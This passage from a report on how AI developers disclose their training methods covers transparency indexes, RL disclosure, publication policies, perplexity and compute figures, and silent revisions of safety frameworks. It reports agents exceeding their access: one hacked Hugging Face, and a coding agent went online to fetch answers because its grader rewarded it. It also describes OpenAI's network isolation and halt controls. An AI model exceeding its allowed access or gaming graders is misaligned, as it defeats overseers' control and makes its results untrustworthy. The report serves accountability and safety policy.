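IBM's result shows that a company can disclose everything on the list, but IBM had less to lose than most. It estimated that its 8-billion-weight model cost $10 million in total, including $2 million for post-training and related experiments. A rival at the frontier would learn little from how IBM trained a model that small. IBM also sells mainly to businesses, and companies that do so earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the inputs to their models. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends mostly on how much a company cares about it. That may be true, but the index can't measure how much full disclosure would harm a company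 whose main advantage is its training methods.

The index also leaves out some important developers. Nvidia declined to take part, though it publishes a great deal about how it trains its models, and Z.ai did not respond.

### Reinforcement learning in system cards

The leading American developers still wrote very little about ordinary agent training in 2026. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, for example, do little more than name it. The training data summaries that both companies have posted under California's AB 2013 are also general. A developer can usefully describe an agent's training in about 250 words, as the invented answer to the EU's form did.

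Developers explain much more about training when it goes wrong, as OpenAI did with the goblins and Anthropic did with the credential-guessing fault. The public therefore knows what share of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts the affected grader scored, but not the number of attempts or what most of them involved.

Developers have good reasons for this imbalance. Users may already have noticed the fault, an explanation can reassure them, and rivals learn more about a mistake than about a successful method. But a developer that finds no faults, or doesn't look for any, may never describe its RL publicly.

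### Developers that publish recipes

Other developers publish enough for outsiders to repeat much of their work. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, released its OLMo 3 models in November 2025 with the data and code for every stage of training, including RL. Nvidia gives batch sizes and numbers of attempts in its report on Nemotron-Cascade 2 and has released RL environments in an open-source library called NeMo Gym.

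Ai2 and Nvidia don't give up much by publishing their training recipes. Ai2 exists to do open research, and Nvidia sells the chips that other developers need in order to follow its recipes. A company that earns its money from access to a better agent would give away part of its product by publishing its recipes.

DeepSeek falls in between. Its December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2 describes how the company generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for training agents, and gives the computation used in post-training as over 10% of that used in pretraining. A competent team could follow the approach but would have to build its own environments.

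Several Chinese developers, including the teams behind Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 and IQuest-Q1, continued to describe agent training in 2026. Their accounts are much more informative than the passages on ordinary training in the American cards.

Open developers also withhold parts of their work, as DeepSeek did with R1's training data. Safety isn't always the reason, since DORA's developers kept their code confidential without mentioning any danger.

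### Whether Chinese developers have become more closed

The best evidence on changes over time comes from *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), which examines 41 open model releases up to August 2026. It applies 24 of the transparency index's indicators to pretraining only. ChatGPT did the first round of scoring, and both authors then checked every score.

DeepSeek's first three releases in the sample each scored 6 out of 24, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. Alibaba's Qwen models fell to 3 but returned to 5. Some American developers also disclosed less over time. Microsoft's Phi models fell from 9 to 3 over three releases, and Google's Gemma fell from 5 to 4. Ai2's OLMo models rose from 15 to 17 and stayed there.

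OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but for OLMo 3 Ai2 added three kinds of information and dropped three others, including the computation used for the final training run. Across all 24 comparisons between consecutive releases, developers added 28 items and dropped 38.

DeepSeek has therefore become less open about pretraining, but there's no sign that Chinese developers in general have. The scores may exaggerate DeepSeek's decline, because Islam and Zaman counted information from an earlier report only if the developer stated that it still applied. A team that reused its old data without saying so would lose points.

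More importantly, they excluded RL and the rest of post-training. If a developer wrote less about pretraining to make room for more about agents, its score would fall even though readers would learn more about what matters most for this report.

The 41 releases also show that a company can publish a model's weights while explaining little about how it trained the model. Of the 27 releases that Islam and Zaman classed as open-weight only, none came with training code or with data described well enough to reproduce, while all 14 fully open-source releases came with both.

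### Publication policies

Few companies have a public rule for deciding which research to publish. Anthropic came close in a 2023 statement of its views on safety, where it made the broad version of the argument for withholding. It wrote that it generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress, and it gave better RL algorithms as an example.

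Anthropic adopted the policy when it had far less revenue to protect, which makes the safety motive more believable. But the policy now also protects a very valuable business, so the company would have a commercial reason to keep it even if it stopped worrying about speed.

Google DeepMind appears to withhold research for more commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish and had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind was most reluctant to release work that competitors could use or that made its Gemini models look bad. Keeping useful work from competitors is ordinary trade secrecy, but withholding unflattering results is more troubling because they are often what outsiders most need to know.

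OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that it would publish less, and left the training method out of its GPT-4 report in 2023. Meta had long been the leading American advocate of open models, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced as AI approached superintelligence.

Companies that restrict publication on security grounds can still describe sensitive work in general terms. Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding other information, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point awarded for that disclosure.

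### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI disclosed an unusual amount about its training process in 2026, though not about its methods. On 18 August it announced that it was slowing development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons. OpenAI's agent had hacked Hugging Face, and there was early evidence that Astra, a model the company was about to release, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its safety framework. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

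A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing "any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind that aviation and nuclear power companies use, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now.

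OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives the fullest account, covering research, use inside the company and public release. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access. The system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

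A rival could copy these safeguards, which would be good, but would learn almost nothing about how to train a better agent. Regulators could therefore ask every developer for a similar account with little downside.

OpenAI's November account doesn't explain why the model reached the internet. His team's coding agent went online because it could find the answers there and the grader rewarded it for submitting them. If something similar happened at OpenAI, blocking the connection would contain the behaviour without removing the incentive. Outsiders would need to know what the tasks rewarded in order to tell whether OpenAI had dealt with the cause. A real safety case for an RL run would have to cover this, so the company's own proposal requires more than the November account provides.

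Anthropic has also published information about its process in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which tracks how much of the company's research AI carries out, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computation. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It based that estimate on ratings from its own models, so outsiders can't readily check it. Even so, the trend is important public information about AI's role in building the next model, and publishing it doesn't reveal how that model is built.

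### What the perplexity figures leave out

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a measure that companies had previously guarded closely. The measure is perplexity, which researchers calculate from a model's average pretraining loss per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's next-token predictions are, so lower is better. A model with a loss of 2.08 has a perplexity of about 8, which means its predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely tokens.

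Pachocki said that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity.

Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own curve. It runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, on a combined measure of ability. Charnock and colleagues had recommended that developers disclose this kind of gap between internal and public models.

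But perplexity doesn't reflect RL. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's curve hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models improved enormously in that time, so nearly all of the progress must have come from post-training and reasoning at length before answering. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and the company acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

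Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found a similar effect in open reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose about half as fast as at the open frontier as a whole, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the best open models gained ten points on a capability scale in a year, models that were no better at predicting text would still gain about five. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models.

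OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore been open about pretraining, which is less informative about agents than RL is. The figures are still useful, because a sudden improvement in pretraining is worth knowing about, and the companies gave up a real secret to publish them. But a developer could report a flat pretraining curve while its RL produced a much more dangerous model.

### How much computation training takes

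Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, a kind of figure that labs normally keep secret for competitive reasons. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that disclosure had a competitive downside but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

McCandlish also said that Anthropic has recommended since June that laws for large developers use a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and so expects the change to affect it more than most of them, which makes the recommendation more credible.

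The disclosure is still vague because it covers "most" models without naming them. One commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the statement would be true even if Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more.

backslashN, who reports that the figure includes RL, thinks it weakens the case for making methods public. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, publishing methods would be reasonably safe because governments would monitor every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If developers can train a leading model with less computation than people assumed, smaller groups of chips that nobody monitors could soon be enough.

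That is a serious objection, but $10^{26}$ operations is still a lot. A chip that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second would take about 2.9 million days, so a developer would need around 30,000 such chips to finish in three months. Many companies and governments could manage that. A criminal gang could not, and would find it cheaper to add agent training to an open model.

The figure also makes Anthropic's methods look more valuable, because a rival with the same number of chips would presumably do worse without them. This strengthens both the company's reason to keep them secret and the public's reason to want to know how quickly they are improving.

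### The call to publish training computation

On 7 December the research publication Our World in Data called on companies to publish the amount of computation used for every model. Ritchie (2026) summarises the argument in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*. Progress that comes mainly from better methods could be much faster than progress that comes mainly from more computation, which is limited by the time it takes to build chip factories and power supplies. Outsiders can't tell which is driving progress, because no company has reported the amount of computation used for any of the leading models on the publication's timeline.

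Researchers at Epoch AI estimate some of the missing numbers, but their estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30. A model estimated at $10^{26}$ operations might have used anywhere from about $3 \times 10^{24}$ to $3 \times 10^{27}$, a range too wide to determine whether California's law covers the model.

Companies already have the figures, and Ritchie thinks they could publish them within a day. A reader objected that companies count operations differently, but a common definition could largely fix this. Publishing a single total also seems unlikely to hurt a company's competitive position much, particularly if every company publishes at the same time.

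For agents, however, a figure for total training computation isn't enough. Two developers might each train a model with $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, one using 5% of them for RL and the other 50%. They would publish the same total, although the second had used ten times as much computation for RL. Publishing a separate figure for RL would be far more informative, but it would also reveal more about a developer's strategy. OpenAI has already withheld the scale of its RL as commercially sensitive.

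### How reliable published commitments are

Developers can change their published safety frameworks after people have started to rely on them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of successive versions. For eight of those revisions, the developer had published some account of what it changed. Zhu checked whether someone who read only that account would learn about every important change.

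Of 392 material changes, readers would have learned nothing about 118, or 30%. For another 134, the developer mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. If those count as undisclosed too, the share rises to

$$\frac{118 + 134}{392} \approx 64\%$$

Excluding new commitments, three-quarters of the changes across all twelve pairs weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where a developer had published an account, it failed to identify 70% of weaker commitments, compared with 52% of stronger ones, on the stricter standard.

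Google DeepMind set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates research, "e.g. 2x" compared with rates from 2020 to 2024. It later replaced the number with "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

Anthropic has the best record of publishing marked-up copies that show every change, having done so for five of its seven revisions. It did not publish one for the largest revision, which contained 86 material changes, and its explanation of that revision did not mention 27 of them.

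Zhu wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions, which were checked by AI models rather than other people. The models often disagreed about whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change. They agreed much more on whether it had mentioned the change at all, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. Neither figure is evidence that a company meant to hide anything, since anyone summarising a long revision will leave things out.

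These findings matter for training because a framework may be the only place where a developer makes a promise that outsiders can hold it to. California requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but Zhu argues that they can comply without listing each altered commitment. For example, a developer that had promised that graders would never see a model's reasoning could delete the promise and explain that it had "updated its approach to training oversight". An auditor in Illinois who checked the developer against only the new version would find no violation, but comparing the two versions would reveal the missing promise. Zhu therefore wants developers to list every material change and its direction.
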